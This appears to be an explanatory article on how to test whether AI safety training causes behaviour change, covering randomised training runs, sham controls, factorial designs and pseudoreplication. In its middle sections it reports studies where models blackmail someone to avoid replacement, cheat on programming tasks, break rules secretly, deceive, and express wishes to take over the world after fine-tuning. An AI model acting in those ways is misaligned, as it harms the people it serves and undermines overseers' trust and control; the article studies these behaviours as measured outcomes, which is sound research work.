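# Testing whether a safety training method causes a change in AI behaviour: randomly assigned training runs and their limits

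## What it means for training to cause a behaviour

A safety training method is a change in how a developer trains an AI model, meant to make the finished model behave better, for example by deceiving people less or refusing to help make a weapon. The usual test of such a method measures some behaviour in a model that went through the training and in the model it started from. If the safety-trained model deceives less, the developer credits the training. That inference relies on a claim about how the model would have turned out without the safety training, which nobody observed. Statisticians have studied claims of this kind for about a century, mostly in research on crops and patients. Much of their work also applies to trained models, some of it better than it does to patients and some of it worse.

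### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, which training adjusts. The first phase, pretraining, uses most of the computing. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Many developers then train the model for a shorter phase on selected material such as code, mathematics and worked instructions. This phase is commonly called midtraining, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

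Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. Safety training can happen at any stage, but it is usually part of post-training.

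Post-training takes much less time than the stages before it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the full history of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), midtraining used 100 billion, and a further phase on long documents used 50 or 100 billion. For the larger model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, most of it on 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about nine. The total cost was roughly $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A team can run a post-training stage several times with different settings, as this one did. Pretraining a second model just for comparison would cost far more.

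A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure and produces one model. The recipe is everything about training that the developer controls: the data, the architecture, the settings and the order of the stages. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, and the base model is the pretrained model from which the compared runs start. The seed is the single starting number from which the computer generates the many random choices in training. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an experiment that trains small agents from scratch on grid-shaped maps, the seed fixes the starting weights, the order of the maps and the random element in the agents' actions. The seed determines less in post-training, because the starting weights come from a checkpoint. When Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) retrained language models by reinforcement learning in *When Do Models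 Admit They Are Wrong?*, a new seed changed the order of the prompts and which answers the model sampled.

Comparing the safety-trained model with its base model has several advantages. The control takes almost no extra work, since the base model already exists. It also doesn't change over time. Doctors distrust before-and-after comparisons because a patient may get better without the pill, but a stored checkpoint will deceive at the same rate next month as it does today. Developers judge ordinary improvements the same way. For example, Ettinger and colleagues report gains after each post-training stage, measured against the previous stage.

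The measured effect of safety training depends on what the safety-trained model is compared with. That model had extra training, and extra training of any kind might have changed its behaviour. This is why some experiments include sham arms, which are controls that get the same amount and form of training without the component being tested. There is also usually only one safety-trained model, trained from one seed, and another seed might have given a different result.

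### Two outcomes for every run

In an invented example, a developer has training examples meant to make a model more honest, and calls the procedure honesty training. The developer scores each finished model by giving it 500 test prompts and counting the deceptive answers. Models from control runs answer deceptively 30% of the time on average, and models from treated runs 20%. The rates for runs that differ only in seed vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

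A run is defined here by its base model and seed, before anyone decides whether to include honesty training. Y(1) is the deception rate the run would end with if honesty training were included, and Y(0) is the rate it would end with if not. These are the run's potential outcomes, and the effect of honesty training on the run is Y(1) − Y(0). The average treatment effect is the average of that difference over a stated set of runs.

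The idea comes from farming. Splawa-Neyman (1923), known in most textbooks as Neyman, imagined a field split into plots in *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He gave each plot a yield for every crop variety under comparison, including those not sown there. He represented the yields as balls in urns, one urn per variety. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others, because a plot can carry only one variety. He showed that the expected difference between the average observed yields of two varieties equals the true difference over the whole field. Rubin (1974) concluded in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* that researchers should randomise whenever they can, but that in many cases they will have to use carefully controlled nonrandomised data.

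Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland (1986) named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. A unit is whatever receives the treatment, which here is the training run. Counting a run's 500 prompts as 500 units is a mistake known as pseudoreplication. Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so the effect of honesty training can only be defined by comparison with something else the developer might have done with that run.

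Suppose, though, that somebody could see everything about four planned runs, all from one base model and each with its own seed.

| Planned run | Y(0), without honesty training | Y(1), with honesty training | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 23% | −11 |
| 2 | 26% | 15% | −11 |
| 3 | 33% | 19% | −14 |
| 4 | 27% | 23% | −4 |
| Average | 30% | 20% | −10 |

An ordinary experiment never yields this table. Each run goes ahead in one form, and half of the entries never come into existence. The developer draws lots, and runs 2 and 3 end up in the treated arm (an arm is one of the conditions under comparison). What remains is this:

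| Planned run | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | ? | ? |
| 2 | ? | 15% | ? |
| 3 | ? | 19% | ? |
| 4 | 27% | ? | ? |

The treated runs average 17% and the control runs 30.5%, a difference of −13.5 points, which is 3.5 points away from the true effect of −10. There are six ways to pick two runs out of four for treatment, and the other five would have given −11, −5.5, −6.5, −14.5 and −9. The six results average exactly −10, so random assignment is unbiased here, which means only that its estimates are right on average. A single experiment can be well off, and with four runs it often will be.

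This happens because each run is in the treated arm in three of the six draws, so every Y(1) in the full table carries the same weight, and so does every Y(0). More generally, suppose m of n runs are treated, and let Zᵢ be 1 if run i is treated and 0 otherwise. The treated average is (1/m) Σ ZᵢYᵢ(1). Random assignment gives every Zᵢ the same expected value, m/n, so the expected treated average is (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(1). This is the average over all n runs, including those whose treated outcome nobody saw. The same argument works for the control average, so the expected difference between the treated and control averages is the average treatment effect. This holds even if the runs differ from each other and the effect varies between them.

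The argument fails without random assignment. Suppose the team looks at early checkpoints and gives honesty training to the two runs that already look most honest, runs 2 and 4. It will measure a difference of −14.5 points every time it does this. Of those points, 7.5 are the real average effect on runs 2 and 4. The other 7 would be there without any honesty training, because runs 2 and 4 would then have averaged 26.5%, compared with 33.5% for the two control runs. Holland calls the raw difference the prima facie causal effect and derives the same split for the case where the effect is constant.

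Random assignment allows a valid comparison between two groups even though they can't be made alike in every way. Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprint of a chapter from 1935, describes a test of a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to sort them. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance of getting everything right. If all the milk-first cups happened to contain sugar, someone who tasted only the sugar would separate the two kinds perfectly and label them correctly half the time, which raises the chance from 1 in 70 to 35 in 70. The experimenter can't solve this by making the cups identical, because the causes that might differ between them are "strictly innumerable". Randomising which cups get the milk first makes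 the 1 in 70 figure correct whatever those causes are.

Hardware can confound a comparison between training runs. Feng and colleagues found that moving a run from one type of GPU to another can change the text it generates from the first training step. If a team trained all its honesty runs on new machines and all its controls on old ones, it could not separate the effect of the honesty training from that of the hardware, even if it had matched everything else.

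### Three assumptions

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, set out the conditions under which a difference between groups of training runs is a causal effect. They note that these conditions usually hold by construction in a well-designed controlled experiment. However, it is easy to run an experiment that looks controlled but violates one of them.

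Exchangeability, written Y(a) ⊥ A for every treatment a, means that a run's potential outcomes are independent of the treatment A it actually received. For example, the treated runs must not be ones that would have been more honest even without the treatment. Random assignment ensures exchangeability, which comparisons between published models generally lack. König and colleagues give the example of newer model families, which reach a given benchmark score with much less computing. Better architectures may explain this, but developers also tuned their training data towards benchmark tasks over the same years.

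Positivity requires every condition of interest to have some chance of occurring, P(A = a) > 0. An experiment with two arms meets this requirement automatically if both contain runs. Positivity fails when, for instance, a company safety-trains all of its large models, because there are then no data on how its large models behave without that training.

The stable-unit assumption has two parts. The first, no interference, is that Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ), so the outcome of run i depends only on its own treatment. This mostly holds for separate runs, but it fails if the team uses a treated model to write or filter the control data, or changes the settings of later runs after looking at earlier ones. The second, which König and colleagues call consistency, is that if Aᵢ = a then Yᵢ = Yᵢ(a), so the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the run got. This requires each treatment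 to have only one version. If two runs in the treated arm used different honesty data under the same name, Y(1) is not one number, and it is unclear what is being averaged.

### An effect for a stated recipe

The quantity that such an experiment is after is what König and colleagues call the recipe-specific treatment effect:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe, a is a change to it, ∅ is no change, y is the outcome, and E is the expected value, the average over whatever remains random. The effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for a stated recipe. For honesty training, the effect is 20% − 30%, or −10 percentage points. The ideal experiment trains many models with the change and many without it, then compares the average outcomes. König and colleagues consider this too expensive for the largest models.

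Which variation counts as random is partly a matter of convention. König and colleagues include the seeds in the recipe, so the expectation covers only variation that the developer cannot control. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead fixes the recipe and averages over seeds. This seems better for a safety method, since whoever adopts the method will probably use a seed that nobody has tried. From here on, a recipe does not include its seed.

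A recipe includes the stages that come after the safety training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies potential outcomes to the stages of training. It estimates how the final model would have behaved if the updates from one stage had not occurred and every other stage had gone ahead. It uses a first-order approximation, which avoids retraining but loses some accuracy. By contrast, a comparison of scores from just before and just after a stage doesn't account for later stages. If a round of reinforcement learning follows honesty training, for example, it could change the effect of the honesty training or remove it entirely.

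### Where models differ from patients

A developer can get around the Fundamental Problem by copying a checkpoint, training one copy with the honesty data and the other without it, and scoring both. A doctor cannot both give and withhold a drug from one patient over the same month. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* describes the general design, in which runs fork at a chosen point and differ in one respect from then on. The branches can also share a seed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which works with a simulated economy, runs every seed under both policies and writes Y(d, s) for the outcome under policy d with seed s. With a shared seed, the developer observes both outcomes for that one checkpoint and seed, so that row of the table is complete.

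Laboratory scientists prepare two samples with care and then assume that both would respond alike. Holland calls this assumption unit homogeneity and says it can be plausible but never proved. It comes closer to being proved for checkpoints than for any laboratory sample. Two copies of a checkpoint are identical to the last bit, and when Feng and colleagues repeated a run with the same seed and execution settings, they got the identical result five times out of five.

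A developer can therefore observe the effect on a single run, but the result may not be very informative. Feng and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic puzzle and recorded how often they admitted to a failed attempt. They saved the complete state of one run at step 150 of 300 and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later answers. Although no treatment was involved, the ten models ended up admitting failure at rates from 11% to 88%. That was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the typical spread was much smaller (the median standard deviation was 10 points). With a spread as wide as in that test, one treated copy and one control copy could easily differ by 50 points by chance. Giving both copies the same seed may help less than hoped, because once the training data differ, the same random numbers are applied to different text.

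Copying a checkpoint lets a developer observe both outcomes for one starting point, but gives no information about seeds the developer did not run or about other base models. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot, an average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". In the table of four runs, the average improvement is 10 points, but a developer who ships the model from run 4 gets an improvement of only 4. Across all the base models the developer might have started from, the effect of honesty training also averages −10 points, but it varies between them with a standard deviation of 6.

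## Choosing what to compare the treated model with

Safety training changes several things at once. In the invented example, a model that has gone through honesty training has had more training steps than its base model, practised the chat format of alternating user and assistant turns, and seen both new topics (situations where a model might deceive someone) and honest answers. The difference in behaviour between the two models is the joint effect of all these changes. Knowing that joint effect may be enough for a developer who only has to decide whether to keep the training stage. But the comparison doesn't show that the honest answers made the model honest, and a developer who moves those answers into another training recipe is assuming that they did.

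The extra training matters because even harmless training often affects a model's safety. Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code, according to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025). In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small amount of harmless fine-tuning undid most of the safety training of some small models, such as Gemma-3-1B. If ordinary chat training alone would raise deception by 3 points, and honesty training as a whole lowers it by 10, then the honesty topics and honest answers together lower it by 13. Comparing the treated model with one that had no extra training would therefore understate their effect. If ordinary chat training lowered deception instead, the same comparison would overstate it.

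### What each control isolates

Each possible control removes a different part of the bundle. For honesty training, the main options are these:

| What the control run gets | What the difference from the treated run measures |
|---|---|
| No extra training | The whole stage, including its length, format and topics |
| The same amount of ordinary chat training | The honesty topics and honest answers together |
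| The same prompts with ordinary answers | The honest answers |
| The same prompts with deceptive answers | The gap between two opposite messages |
| Honesty training with one ingredient removed | That ingredient, when all the others are present |

The second and third rows are sham arms. If a sham arm with ordinary chats also ended at 30% deception, the length and format of the training would have had no net effect. If it ended at 24%, they would account for 6 of the 10 points.

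*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) shows how closely a sham arm can match the real one. In the treated arm, a model learns the words that a teacher model chose on a set of prompts. The control arms differ only in the word attached to each prompt, and keep the same prompts, vocabulary, number of examples, data order, optimiser and number of updates. One control shuffles the teacher's choices to test whether its decisions on particular prompts matter. Another uses a public model's first choices instead of the teacher's, to isolate the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on those prompts. The strictest control uses the same words in the same numbers and matches the difficulty of the prompts, but changes the teacher's answer on half of them, so word frequencies can't be the reason if the treated model still does better.

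Matching the number of examples may not be enough. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared documents with question-answer pairs as ways to teach a model compassion for animals. The model trained on documents scored 77% on their test, and the model trained on question-answer pairs scored 40%. But the first model trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the second model's 0.19 million, partly because training on question-answer pairs usually counts only the tokens in the answers. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the form of the data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and describe their result as a comparison of whole pipelines.

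A control with the opposite message matches the treatment closely in length, format and topic, but it isn't neutral. Suppose models trained on honest answers deceive 20% of the time and models trained on deceptive answers 45%. Most of that 25-point gap could come from the deceptive answers increasing deception, and a third, neutral arm would be needed to tell. This control can show whether the message matters at all, but it gives a poor estimate of how much a developer would gain from the method.

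### Testing two ingredients together

Removing one ingredient at a time runs into trouble when ingredients affect each other. Suppose honesty training consists of example answers and written reasons for being honest. A factorial design tests every combination. Here a run that lacks an ingredient gets the same amount of ordinary text in its place, so the arm with neither is a sham arm. The average deception rates might be:

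| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 30% | 28% |
| With examples | 26% | 20% |

The examples lower deception by 4 points when the reasons are absent and by 8 when they are present. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

(20 − 28) − (26 − 30) = −8 + 4 = −4 points

A team that added each ingredient separately to the sham training would find an improvement of 4 points from the examples and 2 from the reasons, and would expect 6 from the pair. A team that removed each ingredient from the full package would find a loss of 8 points without the examples and 6 without the reasons, which add up to 14. The full package improves the result by 10 points. Both teams measured correctly, but each measured the ingredients in only one setting. Averaged over both settings, the effect of the examples is −6 points and the effect of the reasons is −4.

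A factorial design also uses runs efficiently. With four runs in each of the four cells, all sixteen are used to estimate both the effect of the examples and the effect of the reasons. If the standard deviation across seeds is 4 points, each average effect has a standard error of 2 points. The interaction has a standard error of 4 points, as large as the interaction itself in this example, so sixteen runs would probably be too few to detect it.

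Each extra ingredient in a training recipe doubles the number of possible combinations. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of small language models, which makes 32 combinations, and trained a balanced half of them with two seeds each. Adding one of the changes, a gate on the attention layers, to the plain model reduced the prediction error by 0.019 nats (the unit of that error), about five times the standard deviation between repeated runs. Averaged over the selected combinations, however, the gate raised the error by 0.0018 nats, well within the noise. A safety method that works when its inventors test it on a bare base model could likewise have little effect when a developer adds it to a recipe with several other safety stages.

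Running only half the combinations makes some effects impossible to estimate separately, a problem statisticians call aliasing. In Sengupta's selection, the estimate for the gate also includes any effect that the other four changes have only in combination. More seeds would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the two effects. Attributing the estimate to the gate requires either assuming that the four-way effect is small or training more of the combinations.

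### OpenAI's three arms

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a third arm can change an experiment's conclusion. The researchers tested whether training a model on documents about well-behaved AI makes it behave well. They made three training runs from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One run included midtraining on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems that choose the aligned action. Another used the same amount of text about AI systems that choose the misaligned action. The third skipped midtraining. The documents, which Tice and colleagues had published, took forms such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots.

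All three models then went through the same reasoning training, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so that it couldn't mask or amplify the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on tests of science and competitive programming, so differences in their behaviour are unlikely to be due to differences in general ability.

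The first family of tests used multiple-choice questions about fictional situations much like those in the documents. As expected, models trained on the aligned documents did best, models trained without such documents came next, and models trained on the misaligned documents did worst. The gaps between them were smaller than those Tice and colleagues reported, and were smaller still on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, which resembled the training documents a little less.

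The second family of tests measured behaviour in chat, including compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations selected from real ChatGPT traffic, and behaviour in a scenario where a model facing replacement can blackmail someone. On every test, both midtrained models scored at least as well as the model without midtraining. On most, the two midtrained models scored about the same. The model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on *misaligned* documents did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs about human well-being.

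The third family of tests covered agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Some tests gave the agent a chance to break rules secretly, and others set programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. The ranking of the three models changed from test to test, and their averages did not differ significantly.

The chat results would have suggested a different conclusion if any one arm had been missing. A team with only the aligned documents and the untreated baseline would have seen the scores rise, and would probably have credited the documents' message. With only the misaligned documents and the baseline, it would have concluded that stories about bad AI improve behaviour. With both midtrained arms but no baseline, it would have found little difference on most tests and might have decided that midtraining does nothing in chat.

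OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made AI alignment more salient to the model, which may have helped it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This fits the chat results, but the experiment can't rule out that extra text on any topic would have had the same effect. The baseline model skipped 340 million tokens of training, and nobody trained a model on the same amount of text about an unrelated topic, such as gardening. Such a sham arm would show whether the topic matters. OpenAI also suggests that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests.

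Each arm also had only one run. If the baseline run happened to turn out worse than usual in chat, both midtrained models would look better on many tests at once. Agreement between the tests is therefore weak evidence, because they all measured the same three models. The experiment does give good reason to doubt the simple view that good examples make models good and bad examples make them bad, but the size of any benefit in chat remains unknown.

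### When the training data are supposed to do harm

The same problem arises in research on harmful training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as expressing a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. To find out whether the flaws were responsible, they also fine-tuned models on secure code, and these did not become misaligned. *TAME* (2026) recounts a further control in which the code kept its flaws but the conversation presented it as educational material. Most of the wider misalignment did not appear, so the flaws alone are not enough to explain it.

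A comparison with the original model would not have been enough, because fine-tuning on odd but innocent data can also produce some misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions counted as misaligned. Training on toilet humour produced a rate of 4.52%. A similar rate after training on bad advice would be weak evidence that the model became misaligned because the advice was bad.

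In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used the secure-code control to define emergent misalignment. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, had both versions complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and counted a significant gap between their scores as emergent misalignment. For example, given an opening about being betrayed by a trusted person, the DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Only two of twelve open models showed the effect on both seeds tried.

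A control can match the treated model even more closely if both are trained on the same prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers. They measured how far the rate of each of eight bad behaviours moved from the original model's rate (0) towards the worst possible rate (1). The average shift was 0.233 for the models trained on harmful data and −0.023 for the controls.

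The thirteenth dataset was insecure code. Its control, secure code, has the same subject and format but different prompts. Secure code moved the model Ministral-3-14B by 0.275, more than the harmful datasets did on average, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues suspect that training on code may itself have caused part of the shift they measured for insecure code in this model. They trained one run per combination, so an unusual seed could also explain the result.

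Their results also show that training a control on good answers is a mild safety treatment. For deception, the harmful data shifted the model by 0.429 from the original, but the controls moved by 0.114 in the good direction. The effect is therefore 0.543 when measured against the controls. Both figures are correct, so a report of the effect has to state which comparison it uses.

### Training randomly chosen weights

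A different sham arm suits safety methods that are meant to train the right part of the model. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) search a model for a set of neurons, under 1% of the candidates, that can produce refusals without the others, then restrict safety training to the weights of those neurons. Their control trains the same number of randomly chosen weights with the same objective. Both arms therefore get safety training and differ only in which weights it can change.

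The outcome is the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, so lower is better. The two treated columns show the mean and standard deviation across four seeds.

| Model | Untreated | Random weights | Selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.31% | 20.28% ± 6.00 | 5.48% ± 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.96% | 19.81% ± 3.43 | 11.32% ± 5.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.62% | 12.58% ± 7.00 | 5.35% ± 2.44 |

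The method lowers the attack success rate on Llama by about 45 points compared with the untreated model. Training randomly chosen weights instead lowers it by 30 points, so the choice of weights accounts for about 15. On the other two models, this random control also achieves more than half of the improvement. The search for special neurons seems to help, but much less than the comparison with the untreated model would suggest. With preference tuning, a different training objective, the random control did as well as the method on Qwen, and both reduced the rate to zero.

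The evidence is weaker for Mistral than for Llama. Yu and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts, and all three intervals exclude zero. But the units here are training runs, not prompts. If we use the spread between seeds and treat the two arms as independent, the difference is a little over four standard errors for Llama and only about two for Mistral, which is not convincing with four runs in each arm.

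### One method name, many treatments

Even with a good control, the treatment may have more than one version, since "honesty training" could refer to many different datasets. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) discuss surgery, whose result depends on the surgeon. They write Y(a, k) for a patient's outcome under version k of treatment a, where each surgeon counts as a different version. Randomising who gets surgery doesn't remove the ambiguity, because different surgeons still operate on the treated patients.

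For language models, small differences between versions of a training dataset can matter a great deal. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, turning bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences into code, and insecure code into advice. The intended content stayed the same, but the rate of misaligned answers fell for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. Arguably, the actual content did change. In one of their examples, the advice version of a flawed piece of code adds that fixing the flaw would be needless fuss. This strengthens the point about versions, since even a careful rewrite may change more than the format.

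Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem by accident in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice until it became misaligned, then on safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the realigned model could become misaligned again. The original safe training had changed the length of the answers as well as their content, and the model's apparent resistance to later bad data depended largely on the difference in length.

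Epidemiologists disagree about how precisely an intervention must be specified before its effect can be studied. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes an argument by Hernán and Taubman that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill defined, because exercise and liposuction could reduce weight equally but affect survival differently. The article objects that this standard would stop researchers from treating states like obesity as causes. This is less of a problem for a developer who runs training experiments, since each experiment tests a specific intervention. The problem arises when somebody later describes the result as the effect of "alignment data" or "honesty training" in general.

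A developer can define the treatment far more exactly than a hospital can define surgery, by fixing the data files. The description should also cover the chat template, the number of tokens and which of them count towards the loss, the training settings, where the stage comes in the training sequence, and what the control model gets instead. If the treated and control data differ in a property that isn't part of the method, such as answer length, the developer can equalise it or add a group of runs that varies it separately. The effect is then well defined only for those files.

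Many developers want to make a broader claim, that a *procedure* for writing honesty data works. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that an average over surgeons is the relevant quantity for a patient who can't choose one, and the same reasoning applies here. The developer can use the procedure to produce several datasets and draw one at random for each treated run. If pₖ is the probability of drawing dataset k, the average effect is

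Σ pₖ E[Y(1, k)] − E[Y(0)]

Suppose three equally likely datasets lead to average deception rates of 14%, 20% and 26%, compared with 30% in the control arm. The procedure then lowers the deception rate by 10 points on average, but a team that gets the third dataset can expect a reduction of only 4 points. A developer who tested only one of the datasets could estimate its effect but would not know the effects of the other two.

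## Assigning treatment to runs, not to prompts or users

If a developer trains one model with honesty data and one sham model without it, then gives each model 500 test prompts, the experiment produces 1,000 scored answers, but the sample size for a claim about the training is two. The developer applied the honesty data to a single training run, so all 500 answers from the resulting model reflect the same chance variation in that run.

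Biologists face the same problem when they count animals. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can receive a treatment independently of the others. It may differ from the observational unit, the smallest entity that researchers measure. The guidelines in *Reporting animal research* give the example of an experiment with 24 tanks of 15 fish each. The tank was the experimental unit, so the 360 fish counted as only 24 units. Similarly, the training run is the experimental unit in a test of a training method, and the model's answers are the observational units.

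To find the unit, ask what could have received the treatment while the others went without. The answer depends on the claim:

| Claim | Experimental unit |
|---|---|
| Telling this model to be honest lowers its deception rate | The conversation |
| Honesty training with these data files lowers deception | The training run |
| A procedure for writing honesty data lowers deception | The dataset, with at least one run for each |
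| Access to this model makes people better at a task | The person |

### One run in each arm

Counting a model's answers as if they were separate training runs is pseudoreplication. The term comes from the ecologist Hurlbert (1984), who used it in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* for testing a treatment effect when the treatment wasn't replicated or the replicates weren't independent. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 field studies, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. Biologists were still making the mistake decades later. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parents and measured their offspring, which is similar to training a model and scoring its answers. Only 22% clearly replicated the right unit, and 46% had pseudoreplication.

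In the honesty example, suppose the treated model deceives on 20% of its 500 prompts and the control on 30%. A standard test that treats the answers as independent divides the difference by its standard error:

z = 0.10 / √(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.20 × 0.80/500) = 0.10 / 0.027 ≈ 3.7

If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would turn up about once in 4,000 tries. But the calculation covers only the luck of which prompts were in the test. Two runs of the same recipe also differ by seed, with a standard deviation of 4 points in their underlying rates. Each arm has one run, so that variance enters twice:

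z = 0.10 / √(0.027² + 0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.10 / 0.063 ≈ 1.6

If training had no effect, a gap this large would now turn up about once in nine tries. More prompts would hardly help. With 50,000 prompts per model, the first calculation gives a z of about 37 and the second about 1.8. The 4-point figure for variation between runs also has to come from other data, because one run per arm isn't enough to measure it.

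Extra prompts make the wrong test worse. If honesty training did nothing and both arms averaged 30%, the first test would give a significant difference in about 37% of experiments with 500 prompts, and in about 75% with 5,000. Hurlbert gives a similar example, in which a researcher sprays half of a field with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, but the two halves already differ slightly in beetle density. With three samples from each half, a test gives a spurious effect 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With 300 samples from each, it does so 88% of the time. If the researcher instead assigns the herbicide at random to many separate plots, the rate stays at 5% regardless of the number of plots.

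The prompt-level test is a valid way to find out whether these two particular models differ. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, distinguish between evaluating a system, which is already trained and will be deployed unchanged, and evaluating the method that produced it. Evaluating the systems is enough for a company deciding which of two finished models to release. But a developer who wants to know whether to use honesty training next time needs to evaluate the method, and has to include the variation between runs.

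Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SHARD*, which tests a method that trains models on their own reworked answers to sensitive questions to make them more helpful without making them less safe. They fine-tuned seven open models with a single training seed. A judge model preferred the new answers of Llama 3.1 8B on 89.7% of prompts and the original answers on 9.1%. Tests that compared answers prompt by prompt gave p-values below 0.001 for most models. They did not have enough computing power to retrain every model from several seeds, so they used two of the trained models to generate answers to 50 prompts five times. The win rates moved by only a few points. They acknowledge that this "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining".

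That is the right conclusion, since new answers from one model are repeat measurements of one unit. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* makes the same point about two blood samples from one rat. The gap for Llama is so large that an unlucky seed would probably not reverse it. For Mistral 24B, where the judge preferred the original answers by 54.3% to 38.4%, another seed might well have changed the result, even though the prompt-level p-value was 0.002. Some retraining may also have been feasible, since fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, took less than five hours on four GPUs, and the smaller ones needed less.

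The choice of unit can determine whether a result is significant. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), which compares two penalty settings for classifiers, deliberately includes an invalid analysis to show this. That analysis treats 90 pairs of scores as independent, although some are two readings of the same trained run, and so overstates the effective sample size about tenfold. The differences are significant in that analysis but not in the correct one.

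Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to reduce each independent run to one number, such as its average, and to do all the statistics on those numbers. Hurlbert gives the same advice and adds that more elaborate nested analyses have no more power to detect a treatment effect. Extra prompts still help by making each run's number more precise.

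Several finished models may count as only one treated unit. If a team does the honesty training once, saves the checkpoint, and puts four copies through reinforcement learning with different seeds, it has four models but only one run of honesty training. If that run went unusually well, all four models benefit. Counting them as four units is the mistake Hurlbert describes with aquaria that share a filter or a heater, where one fault affects the whole group. To get four treated units, the team has to start four separate runs before the honesty training.

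A single run per arm can still be useful. Hurlbert accepts that it may be the only option when replication costs too much, and objects only to statistical tests that give the result "an unmerited veneer of rigor". Twenty years later, in a reply to critics, Hurlbert added that valid tests exist for some experiments without treatment replication.

### Trials that randomise people

Most experiments described as randomised trials of AI assign people, not training runs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) defines such trials as ones that randomly give participants different access to AI and measure the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. They are also known as human uplift studies. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 of these studies,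 which had a median of 110 participants. Many of the studies concerned biology, and seven tried to assess how much a language model could help someone who wanted to do harm.

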